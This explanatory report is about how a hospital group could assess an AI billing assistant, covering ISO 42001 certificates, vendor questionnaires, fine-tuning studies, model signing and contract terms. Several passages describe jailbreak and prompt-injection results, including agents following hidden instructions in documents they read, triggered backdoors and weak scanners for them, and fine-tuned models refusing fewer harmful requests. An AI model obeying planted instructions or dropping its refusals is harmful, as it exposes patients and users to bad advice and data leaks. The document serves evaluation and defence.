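Disclosure helps a buyer only if it shows how a model will behave or how its supplier will respond when something goes wrong. Suppose two contractors bid to build the hospital group's billing assistant. One sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the other sends twenty pages of answers to the group's questionnaire. The group has to decide what it can learn from either document about an assistant that nobody has built yet.

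### How a company earns the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023 and applies to organizations that develop, provide or use AI. It has the same structure as ISO 27001, the information security standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that sets security guidance for online services, says in *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* that the auditable requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An annex lists controls for AI risks.

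The contractor first writes a scope statement naming the activities and AI systems that its management system covers. The statement could include its customer-service assistants and leave out a tool that sorts job applications. An auditor would then have no reason to look at that tool.

The contractor next makes two assessments. The risk assessment covers what could go wrong for the contractor, how likely it is and what to do about it. The impact assessment covers what the AI could do to other people. If a patient mentions chest pain and gets a chatty reply, that belongs in the impact assessment even if the patient never complains. Requiring the contractor to write down such harm is useful, because the formula that Moreira Tomei and colleagues use for a company's decisions leaves it out unless somebody adds it. But the contractor writes the assessment and decides which harms are acceptable.

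The contractor then compares its precautions with Annex A of ISO 42001, which contains 38 controls in nine groups, according to the training company RiskProfs. The controls cover areas such as policies, data, testing and information for users. In a statement of applicability, the contractor records which controls it uses and why it left out any others.

One group of controls in ISO 42001 covers suppliers and customers. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, a company must allocate responsibilities along its supply chain, ensure that its use of suppliers' AI fits its own approach, and consider its customers' needs. A contractor that builds on Alibaba's Qwen would therefore need some way of deciding whether Qwen is acceptable. The controls apply only to the contractor, so Alibaba would not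 have to answer any questions. IAPP calls the standard "light on detail".

The contractor also has to audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct any problems it finds. Outside auditors then mostly read documents in the first stage and judge whether the contractor is ready for the second, when they check whether staff do what the documents describe. If the contractor has promised to test every fine-tuned model before release, an auditor might pick two recent releases and ask for the test records. The contractor has to address any failure to meet a requirement, which auditors call a nonconformity, to get or keep the certificate.

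A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits during that time. According to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Vaidya, 2026), a personal guide to the standard, these audits always cover how the company monitors and corrects itself, with particular attention to AI systems added since the second-stage audit. An AI incident can prompt an extra audit.

The buyer sees much less than the auditor does. In April, the Austrian certifier CIS (2026) issued a certificate to two software companies, Semantic Web Company and Ontotext, that is valid until April 2029. It confirms that their management system meets the standard and refers to the October 2025 version of their statement of applicability, a spreadsheet. To find out which controls the companies use and which they left out, a customer has to ask for the spreadsheet.

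### Rules for the certifiers

Certifiers were already issuing ISO 42001 certificates in 2024, according to Vaidya, but ISO did not publish its standard for those certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, until July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can also use it. According to the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a new certification market needed specific criteria for auditors' competence.

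In the final draft of the standard, ISO wanted audit teams to know the technical field they were auditing, such as language processing, and the sector where the client uses it, such as healthcare. Under the draft, a certifier may not advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if the work is called an inspection or assessment. How long an audit should take depends partly on how many people are involved in the client's AI work.

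The draft also requires certifiers to have insurance or something equivalent, but adds that "This is not product liability." The coverage is for breaches of the organizational duties in ISO/IEC 42001, so the hospital group can't count on it to pay a patient who followed the assistant's bad advice.

These rules deal with incompetent auditors and some conflicts of interest, but the company seeking the certificate still hires and pays the certifier, as vendors hire their own laboratories under Common Criteria.

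### No pass mark for a model's answers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to evaluate its AI but doesn't set the result the AI has to reach. One contractor might require its assistants to quote patients the right balance 99.9% of the time, while another settles for 97%. If patients ask about 1,000 balances a day, the first contractor's assistants could misquote one a day and the second's thirty. Both contractors could document their reasons, run the tests, keep the records and get certificates that look the same.

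Management standards deliberately set no single accuracy target, because they have to suit a bank, a toy maker and a hospital. An ISO 42001 certificate is still fair evidence of organizational practices that filters cannot replace, such as whether anyone reads the logs and who can switch the assistant off outside working hours. Other things being equal, a contractor with a working incident procedure is a better choice than one without. But there is reason for caution even here, since some British companies with ISO 27001 certificates for information security lacked basic security controls.

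ISO notes that certifiers can make ISO/IEC 42006 part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme could be stricter and set pass marks for billing assistants. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's certificate covers its management system or the product.

Buyers also need to check a certificate's scope when a vendor uses other companies' models. ServiceNow, which sells business software, says in a footnote that its certificate covers only the management system behind its AI, including tools that use third-party models. The certificate applies to how ServiceNow manages those tools, so it doesn't certify the models' developers. Oracle has several certified management systems, each covering different services, so a customer needs to find the one that covers the service it is buying.

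### What IBM's certificate says about Granite

Granite is IBM's family of open models, which companies can download under Apache 2.0. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, IBM employees Gauthier and Leist announce that the management system for the Granite language models has an ISO 42001 certificate. Schellman, an American certifier, did the audit in 2025. It took less than three months and found no nonconformities.

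The announcement describes the scope carefully in some places and loosely in others. It quotes David Cox, who runs IBM's work on AI models, saying "Granite is now the first open model family to meet that bar." Nemko Digital, part of a testing company, goes further and calls the models themselves the first open-source ones to be certified. A purchasing officer could easily conclude from such wording that somebody had tested Granite's answers against an international standard.

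The officer may reasonably infer that IBM had a system for managing its Granite language models and that an accredited outsider had examined it. That is more than most developers of open-weight models can offer. The certificate covers only language models, so the officer can't infer the same about IBM's Granite models for time-series forecasting. A buyer who plans to use Granite Guardian, IBM's models for filtering harmful questions and answers, should ask whether the certificate covers them.

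Most of the evidence about Granite's behaviour comes from work other than certification. Gauthier and Leist say IBM goes beyond what certification requires by stress-testing the models against attacks, signing them digitally and supporting open benchmarks. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that about 80 written policies set out how the model should answer sensitive questions, and that researchers generated practice questions and answers for each policy to train the model. IBM also checks Granite against safety benchmarks and trains it further where it does badly. To judge whether Granite will handle medical questions sensibly, the hospital group would learn more from those benchmark results and the relevant policy than from the certificate.

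The certificate covers IBM's management, so it does not lapse when IBM releases a new model. IBM already publishes instructions for checking Granite 5.0. Keeping the certificate valid across releases avoids the problem that Common Criteria has with patches, but it also means IBM can release a new Granite model under the same certificate before any outsider has examined the model.

If the contractor fine-tunes Granite on the hospital group's billing conversations, IBM's certificate doesn't show whether the contractor tested the result or removed patients' names from the examples, because IBM had no part in that work. The digital signature doesn't help either. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users of older versions to make sure, before checking the signature, that they haven't added, removed or modified any files. The check would therefore fail on the finished assistant, just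 as it would if a criminal had altered the file.

The group can still use the signature if it checks the download before the contractor starts and keeps an untouched copy. The contractor can then sign its own version, so the group knows it is running the file it accepted. The group would also learn more from a certificate for the contractor's management system than from IBM's, if the contractor's certificate covers fine-tuning for customers.

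### What vendors wrote when governments asked

Questionnaires could fill some of these gaps, since a buyer can ask about a particular product. Kuehnert and colleagues examined how this worked for American state and local governments by scoring the 39 completed AI FactSheets against a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. Two researchers scored each answer separately, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), and settled disagreements by discussion.

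The vendors did best at describing what their products were for, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten the middle one, which leaves seven with the highest. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. On evaluation, 22 again got the lowest score, and 21 sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

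None of the numbers that vendors did supply came from a publicly available test set, so buyers couldn't use them to compare products. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but a buyer couldn't tell how hard the questions were. Another, asked about performance, cited a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were right.

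The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors expected their answers to become public under freedom of information laws, and one considered its methods a competitive advantage. Many built on other companies' models and did not know what was in the training data. Some wanted a standard checklist of common models, because so many products use the same ones.

This last difficulty is partly different for open-weight models. A vendor that builds on a closed model has access to neither the training data nor the weights. With an open-weight model, the vendor usually can't see the training data either, but it can run any test it likes on its own copy, so it has much less excuse for leaving the evaluation section blank. IBM and NVIDIA publish a good deal about how they trained their open models, so vendors using Granite or Nemotron could also answer more of the data questions.

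Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the forms with pilots, system testing or independent audits, and advise the coalition against basing a quality certification on the answers alone. Both sides told them that a FactSheet could start a useful conversation. One public employee said that a vendor "felt safe in the relationship" and so gave an honest but imperfect answer, which the two then worked on together. A vague answer can also suggest a follow-up question. If a vendor writes that people review the system's decisions to prevent bias, the buyer can ask who those people are and how often they overrule the system.

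To use the form this way, a purchasing department must employ someone who can ask the second question. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often relied instead on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as signs of sound practice, although no comparable certificates covered a model's behaviour or bias.

All the buyers in the study were public bodies, which limits how far the findings apply to companies. A business can promise to keep a vendor's answers confidential, and a large one can refuse to buy until it gets better answers. But public employees had agreed on the questions in advance, and the coalition kept a registry of answers. Companies' questionnaires usually stay private, so outsiders can't score them.

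### The questionnaires companies use

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance released the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 controls in 18 areas, and turned it into a questionnaire for AI suppliers in this private market. Suppliers of online services already use the Alliance's older cloud questionnaire, which has mostly yes-or-no questions with space for an explanation. A supplier can publish its answers once for many customers, so smaller buyers get answers they could not have demanded.

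The section on model security is the most relevant to open-weight models. It includes questions on scanning model files for malicious content, checking that nobody has altered them, and assessing the risks of open models before using them. These are sensible precautions, and a contractor that has never thought of scanning downloaded files may start after reading the question.

But "Yes, we assess the risks of open models" could describe a week of adversarial testing or a ten-minute look at the licence. The hospital group would learn more from questions with answers it can check:

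- Which model, version and file did you start from, and what is the file's fingerprint?
- What did you change, and who did the training?
- Which tests did you run on the changed version, on what date, and how many attempts failed?
- Will you give us the test questions so that we can run them ourselves?

A contractor can lie in reply to these too, but its answers would be specific enough to check. The group can compare the fingerprint with the one the developer published and repeat the tests. If the contract includes the answers as warranties, a false answer is also a breach. A supplier that rents its model from a host may be unable to give a fingerprint, but the group at least learns that it needs to speak to the host.

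These detailed questions take a contractor longer to answer than a checklist, so a buyer can't send them to hundreds of suppliers and expect good answers. Buyers would do better to screen suppliers with the general questionnaire first and ask the detailed questions only about products that deal with patients, money or confidential records.

### The allegations against Delve

A buyer who relies on an auditor also needs the auditor to have done the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing for audits, of helping customers fake that preparation. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), the company gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened and wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. The author says that over six months almost all of Delve's clients went through two audit firms,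 which approved the reports without proper checks. The allegations mainly concern SOC 2 reports but extend to ISO 27001 certificates.

Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it is an automation platform and does not issue compliance reports. In a later post, it says that independent, licensed firms issue them. Delve has also called the posts accusing it a mix of fabrications, selective screenshots and data taken out of context, and said that policy templates are standard in its industry. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders described the source as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". It also reported Delve's removal from Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, which one founder described as parting ways.

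The anonymous author had been a Delve customer but also had a grievance, and the disputed claims about the auditors are harder to judge from outside than the account of the software. The author admits, against their own interest, that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them, and that Delve's public page about the company's security helped it close deals before it had done the work. If that is true, the company, its adviser and its auditor all had something to gain from a quick, clean report, and the customers who read it were misled.

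The case is relevant to AI certificates, although the allegations are mostly about something else. Delve's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, includes ISO 42001 among the standards it supports. The conflict-of-interest rules in ISO/IEC 42006 apply to certifiers, whereas Delve describes itself as a company that helps customers prepare for certification. A certifier that follows those rules could still receive invented records from a client, and its auditors would have to detect them, for example by interviewing the people who supposedly attended the meeting.

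*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability themselves. The hospital group can look up the certificate in the certifier's own register, check that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and ask the contractor for two or three of the records behind the certificate. An unusually fast audit is a reason to ask for more records, but it doesn't prove the certificate is flawed. IBM's audit took less than three months, and IBM already had many of its procedures in place.

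### Tests that the seller didn't commission

The best evidence for a buyer would come from somebody who tested the model itself and had no stake in the sale. Published weights make this easier, because a laboratory can download and test the model without asking the developer.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, of which only OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight. When testers made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, by planting hostile instructions in what they read. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as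 likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models.

The second result is more useful to the hospital group. Few patients will ask a billing assistant for help with a crime, but the assistant will read insurance letters from strangers, and one of them may contain hidden instructions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have shown the group that the DeepSeek model was so much easier to mislead this way. A contractor proposing that model would have to explain how its own safeguards made up for the weakness.

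Such evaluations also have limits. The center is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to win customers abroad, so a buyer should give more weight to tests that others can repeat than to the choice of models or the wording of a press release. The testers examined only a few of the millions of models on Hugging Face. Developers also release new models quickly, and DeepSeek has released V4-Pro since the tests. The results from September 2025 show that an open-weight model can do far worse than its competitors on a property that matters to buyers, but they are a poor guide to choosing a model in December 2026.

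Some outside scores that look like tests of a model actually rate how much its developer discloses. On one of these, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM's Granite got 95%, 23 percentage points above the next developer, according to IBM Research. A developer that published thorough evidence of a serious weakness could also do well on the index. Granite's score is a good reason to expect that IBM's documents will answer a buyer's questions.

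NIST tested the model files as DeepSeek and OpenAI published them. If the contractor has fine-tuned one of those models, the group can use NIST's results to choose a starting point, but it needs the same tests on the contractor's version before it lets patients use the assistant.

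## Whether a safety requirement holds after customization

Suppose the contractor picks a model that did well in an outside laboratory's tests and trains it on several thousand of the hospital group's billing conversations. The training can make the model less careful, even though none of the conversations mentions weapons or self-harm and nobody involved wants that result. How much less careful it becomes depends on the model, the examples and partly on chance, so the group can't predict it from the laboratory's results.

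### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. Fine-tuning then changes the same weights for another purpose, in this case until the billing assistant's replies resemble those of the billing staff. Dangerous requests never come up in the staff's conversations, so the training does nothing to preserve the refusals, and a change that improves the billing answers may weaken them. The staff are also trying to help in nearly every reply in the file, which pushes the model towards helping with any request.

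In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on innocuous general-purpose examples and found that both gave more harmful answers afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ordinary questions with answers written by people, then repeated the training with answers the model had written itself. The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than on the human-written ones. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new material, which is what fine-tuning is meant to add.

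*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on 100 harmless examples was enough to severely weaken a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic text won't flag such examples, because they contain none. A contract clause that requires "clean" training data is still worth having, but it would not prevent this loss of safety.

### Measurements on models adapted for business

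In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on harmless examples from up to five fields. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests before and after training, averaging over seven public test sets. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field, the model refused less often after training. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

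| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Each combination had only one run, so small differences mean little. Results also varied across the seven test sets. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another, so a contractor could truthfully report either number.

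Their example closest to the hospital group's is a clinical assistant made by training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, so a buyer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

A general safety test can also miss a loss of safety in the buyer's own field. Seth and colleagues trained another model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for harmful requests in general fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But it refused none of the prompts that pressed it to lend unfairly, and 96% of its answers to them gave reasons such as the applicant's sex or religion. Most of the fault was there before the training, when the model refused just 8.3% of those prompts and gave such reasons in 67% of its answers.

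Some of the losses don't involve refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained on medical text. In some cases the patient contradicted the evidence, for example by denying that he drank when laboratory results showed liver damage from alcohol. Under this pressure, the original model abandoned 27% of its correct judgments and the medical version abandoned 50%. Each figure is based on about thirty cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A billing assistant faces a milder form of the same problem when a patient insists that the insurer has already paid.

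Other studies found smaller effects. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance. Those with safety training complied with harmful requests 3.3 percentage points more often on average, though the rise reached 10.3 points for Gemma 2 on healthcare. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared Meta's instruction-trained version of a small Llama model with eight other versions, seven published by third parties and one Meta's own base model, which never had safety training. The eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. Without the base model, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and one version improved by 6.2. A similar group of Qwen models showed no average loss in safety.

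Medical training made one family of models safer and three others less safe, according to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). *JMedEthicBench* (2026) reports that medical training lowered scores on a Japanese test of medical safety in conversation, from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

The kind of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Paramkusham used mostly exam questions, contract clauses and other material with short, fixed answers, and the maths examples in Seth and colleagues' study also did little damage. The large losses came from general instructions, legal and medical material, and, for some models, code. Several thousand chats between patients and billing staff probably resemble the second group more than the first. That is a guess, but the hospital group would be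 unwise to plan on a loss of only three points.

### Repairing the loss

Engineers can often restore some of the safety that fine-tuning removed. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for a medical version of Llama 2 in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They identified the internal signal that accompanies refusals in the original model and strengthened it in the medical model without further training. With an early version of this repair, an automated attack that searches for wordings to get past refusals succeeded 4% of the time, down from 31%.

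Seth and colleagues compared a similar quick patch with redoing the fine-tuning under a method designed to protect refusals. For the legal version of Llama 3.1 8B, the patch raised refusals from 51.9% to 72.8%, and redoing the fine-tuning raised them to 93.6%. The second method requires the training examples, which only the contractor has unless the contract also gives the hospital group a copy.

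Repairs to a model's safeguards can fail or damage the model. One method that Seth and colleagues tried reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero. Paramkusham mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the models then complied with harmful requests 9.6 points more often on average than after ordinary fine-tuning. So if a contractor says it has "restored the safeguards", the buyer has reason to run the tests again.

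### Refusals, missing knowledge and outside filters

Refusals are in the weights, and they are among the easier safety properties to lose by accident. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data should have a more lasting effect, since training on billing conversations can't teach a model to break into computers. But it only partly works. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Much of the skill presumably comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

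Buyers who don't have the training data can't easily confirm that such material was left out, so they can only test what the model can do. Leaving it out protects people other than the buyer, since the hospital group has little to fear from its own billing assistant's hacking skills. A company that wants the missing knowledge can add it by training the model on its own material.

A filter outside the model is a separate program, so fine-tuning the model doesn't change it, but more of the messages it misses may then get a bad reply. Suppose the hospital's filter catches 95% of messages that mention symptoms and the model alone mishandles 13% of the rest. Patients then get a bad reply to 0.65% of all messages that mention symptoms. If fine-tuning raises the model's failure rate to 42.5%, as it did on HarmBench for the clinical assistant, that figure rises to 2.1%, about three times as high.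 The real figure could be worse, because the model may well mishandle the same oddly worded messages that get past the filter.

Compression calls for the same caution. Shen and colleagues tested a compressed Qwen model that ranked urgent cases correctly 97.5% of the time when the descriptions were tidy. When the same kind of information was buried in a rambling account, its score for picking out what mattered fell by 60%. They blame compression, but they compared the model with a different uncompressed one, Qwen3-Max, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A buyer can measure the effect of compression more reliably by testing the same model before and after compressing it.

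### What Microsoft and NVIDIA advise

The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance that Scovetta announced gives companies a shared vocabulary for these problems, along with evaluations and controls. According to Markovic, it sorts risks into five categories, which it divides into 30 more specific types. The billing assistant could run into all five:

- cybersecurity, if an uploaded insurance letter contains hidden instructions
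- data protection, if one patient sees another's bill
- content, if the assistant gives dangerous medical advice
- human and AI interaction, if a patient trusts a friendly reply and doesn't call a nurse
- bias, if it explains payment plans less fully to patients who write poor English.

Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks, according to the paper. This happened to the clinical assistant.

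Its most distinctive advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should confirm that the file it received is the one the developer published before testing what the model does. Behavioural tests can't confirm this, because an altered copy may answer every test question as the original would. If a model comes without a signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk. This order makes sense for the hospital group, since checking a signature takes minutes and a proper round of tests may take weeks. Even if the signature is valid, rushing the tests would be a mistake.

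### How signing works and where it stops

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. The publisher computes a fingerprint for each file, including the weights and settings, lists the fingerprints in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The buyer recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy, compares them with the manifest, and verifies the signature with the publisher's public certificate. If anybody has changed a single weight, the fingerprint won't match. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends signing as a basis for trust between model makers and users.

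A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the model refuses anything, that the publisher tested it, or that the publisher is honest. The format also allows optional notes, such as how the publisher trained the model, but the signature is valid even if the notes are false. As with Granite, the developer's signature no longer matches once the contractor fine-tunes the model.

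Cisco has released a free tool that checks two models' structure and weights for signs of common ancestry, which would be useful after an accident. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) points out that people investigating a fault in a model of unknown origin can't tell whether the fault came from the parent model or from the fine-tuning. A hospital that has kept an untouched copy of the parent can give both models the same question and often find out within the hour.

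Signing can't reveal hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger either, and methods of detecting it are still weak. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner gets a model to reproduce text it has memorized and scores suspicious fragments as possible triggers, according to OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. It doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but it does need the model's files, so the customer of an online product can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The security company ProjectDiscovery, which planted such behaviour in a small model as a demonstration, warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" it, as Markovic reports. A clean scan is therefore modest evidence that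 a model has no hidden behaviour, and the group should still limit what the assistant can reach.

### An acceptance test for the billing assistant

ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't set a pass mark for a model's answers, so the hospital group has to set its own. One of its requirements is that the assistant hand the conversation to staff whenever a patient mentions symptoms. The group wants good evidence that the assistant fails to do this less than 1% of the time.

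If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99^n. The group needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The assistant must therefore handle 299 messages in a row correctly for the group to say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is under 1%. An assistant that failed 1% of the time or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. Showing a rate under 0.1% takes 2,995 messages without a failure. Dividing three by the target failure rate gives roughly the number of messages needed, so 1,000 messages without a failure support a claim that the rate is under about 0.3%.

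A good contractor can fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the group's limit, would still fail at least once in the 299 messages about a quarter of the time. If the group uses 473 messages and permits one failure, it gets the same confidence, and that assistant passes about 92% of the time. The contract should also cap the number of tries, and each try needs new messages, because an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing on one try but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five.

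The calculation assumes that the messages are independent and resemble what patients will send. Testing 299 rewordings of one message about chest pain shows little more than testing it once. Random sampling from past billing conversations wouldn't work either. If one message in 2,000 mentions a symptom, a sample of 299 will probably contain none. Nurses and billing staff could write the messages, covering different symptoms, languages and levels of alarm. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) suggests what else clinicians might check, including medication precautions, privacy, and the worst answers a model gives when someone deliberately misuses it.

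The percentages don't apply to deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for inputs that make the assistant fail instead of drawing them at random. Before Chhabra and colleagues repaired the medical Llama 2 model, it refused all 100 of the plain harmful requests they tried, but the automated attack still succeeded 31% of the time. So the group needs a separate test in which skilled people try to make the assistant misbehave, and it should report the result as a list of what they tried and what worked.

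The group also has to mark the answers correctly. Paramkusham's software recognized refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". At first it missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe, which made one model look several times more dangerous than it was. The group's staff should read every failure and a sample of the passes. They should also include ordinary billing questions in the test, because an assistant that hands every conversation to staff would pass the symptom test but be useless.

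A pass applies only to the version the group tested. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that the training starts from. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. A contractor that repeats last month's fine-tuning with a few new examples has therefore made a different model, and the group needs to send the 299 messages again. It also needs to send them again after a change to the filter, the standing instructions or the degree of compression. With five requirements at this level, each change means about 1,500 messages. Software can send them overnight, so most of the work is writing new messages and reading the answers.

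Testing is unsuitable for some requirements. If 1,000 patients a day ask an assistant about their bills, a 0.1% failure rate could mean that one patient a day sees someone else's balance. Restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient's own records prevents this altogether, and an engineer can check the restriction in the code.

### Terms for the contractor

The table drafts requirements that the hospital group could put to its contractor and enforce.

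| What the contract says | How the group checks |
|---|---|
| You start from this model and this version, and use no other model's weights. | Compare the file's fingerprint with the developer's before training, and the finished weights with the original afterwards. |
| You give us the finished weights, the training examples and the settings. | Load the weights and have another engineer repeat the training. |
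| The training examples contain no patients' names or account numbers. | Search the examples. |
| The assistant hands to staff at least 472 of 473 new messages that mention symptoms. | Write the messages in-house, keep them from the contractor until the test, and read the results. |
| It answers at least 95% of ordinary billing questions correctly. | Use past questions that the contractor has never seen. |
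| On these named public tests, it refuses harmful requests at most five points less often than the original model. | Run both models with the same software and settings. |
| No changed version reaches patients until it has passed all of these tests. | Sign each version that passes, and set the servers to reject any file without that signature. |

The contract should define when one model counts as derived from another, because Cisco reports that licensors, standards bodies and AI laboratories don't agree on this. The definition should cover at least models that start from another model's weights or merge them in. A ban on Chinese models, which some hospitals may want, raises the same problem. According to NVIDIA documentation cited by Cisco, some Nemotron models use weights from Alibaba's Qwen, so the lawyers will have to decide whether the ban covers an American model that uses Chinese weights.

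A customized model can pass the comparison with the original and still be unsafe if the original was unsafe. Before any fine-tuning, the four models in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) scored between 53 and 100 out of 100 for safety on requests about illegal activity. A contractor that starts from the weakest of them could keep its safety score almost unchanged and still deliver a model that helps with crimes. The group should also set a minimum score.

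Some other reasonable-looking terms can't be checked. The contractor can't know that a model contains no hidden behaviour, that it will resist every attempt at manipulation, or that the developer left out the data it says it left out. A promise that fine-tuning has not weakened the model's safeguards can be checked only for the safeguards somebody thought to test. If the contractor signs such promises, the group gains no information about the model, only a possible claim for damages that is worth no more than the contractor can pay. The group would do better to ask for specific work, such as a scan for hidden triggers and a week of attempted attacks, with a written report on both.

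Cooley advises companies that run their own open-weight models to build in human review and technical validation. The group's terms provide both for its own patients. The terms could also influence developers indirectly. A contractor that loses a month's fee because a model's refusals collapsed during training will probably try a different model next time. If enough contractors did this, developers would have a reason to publish how well their models hold up after fine-tuning. For now, a contractor would have to train both Qwen and Granite to compare them on this.

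## What insurers ask for and what they exclude

A contractor that loses a month's fee has a reason to do better, but the fee may be tiny compared with the harm. If the billing assistant gives a chatty reply to a patient with chest pain and she dies, her family may sue the hospital group for millions. The group buys liability insurance against such lawsuits, which puts the insurer's money at risk. That gives the insurer a reason to care how the assistant works, provided that the policy covers AI and the insurer can find out how the assistant works.

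### Why insured companies may take less care

Insurance can also make a company less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose mishandled medical messages cost the hospital group an average of $200,000 a year in claims, and a nurse who reviewed suspicious conversations would cost $60,000 a year and halve those claims. Without insurance, the group saves $100,000 in claims, so it hires the nurse. If an insurer pays 80% of every claim, the group saves only $20,000, which is less than the nurse costs, so it doesn't hire the nurse.

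The insurer would save $80,000 if the group hired the nurse, so it has a reason to encourage the hire. Any cut in the premium between $40,000 and $80,000 would leave both better off. The insurer could also make the review a condition of cover, refuse to insure the assistant without it, or make the group pay a larger share of each claim. If the group promised to hire a nurse and didn't, the insurer might refuse to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these tools along with coaching customers, funding safety research and lobbying for stricter laws.

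Most of these tools require the insurer to know whether the nurse exists and reads the conversations. According to CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for, or whether the controls they describe are real. The companies with the riskiest AI are the most eager to buy cover, a problem called adverse selection. An insurer that cannot tell them from careful companies has to charge everyone more or sell less.

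### Why Trout would start with catastrophes

Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses more than make up for moral hazard. He compares an insured company with an uninsured one that still faces lawsuits and could lose customers. An insurer can improve on this baseline only if the company's own incentives are too weak and the insurer has the means and motive to act.

Incentives to prevent harm are weakest for catastrophes. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, even if its product does $1 billion of damage, so it has little reason to spend money preventing the rest. Founders may also be overconfident or in a hurry to win market share. An insurer that would owe far more than $5 million has good reason to demand precautions.

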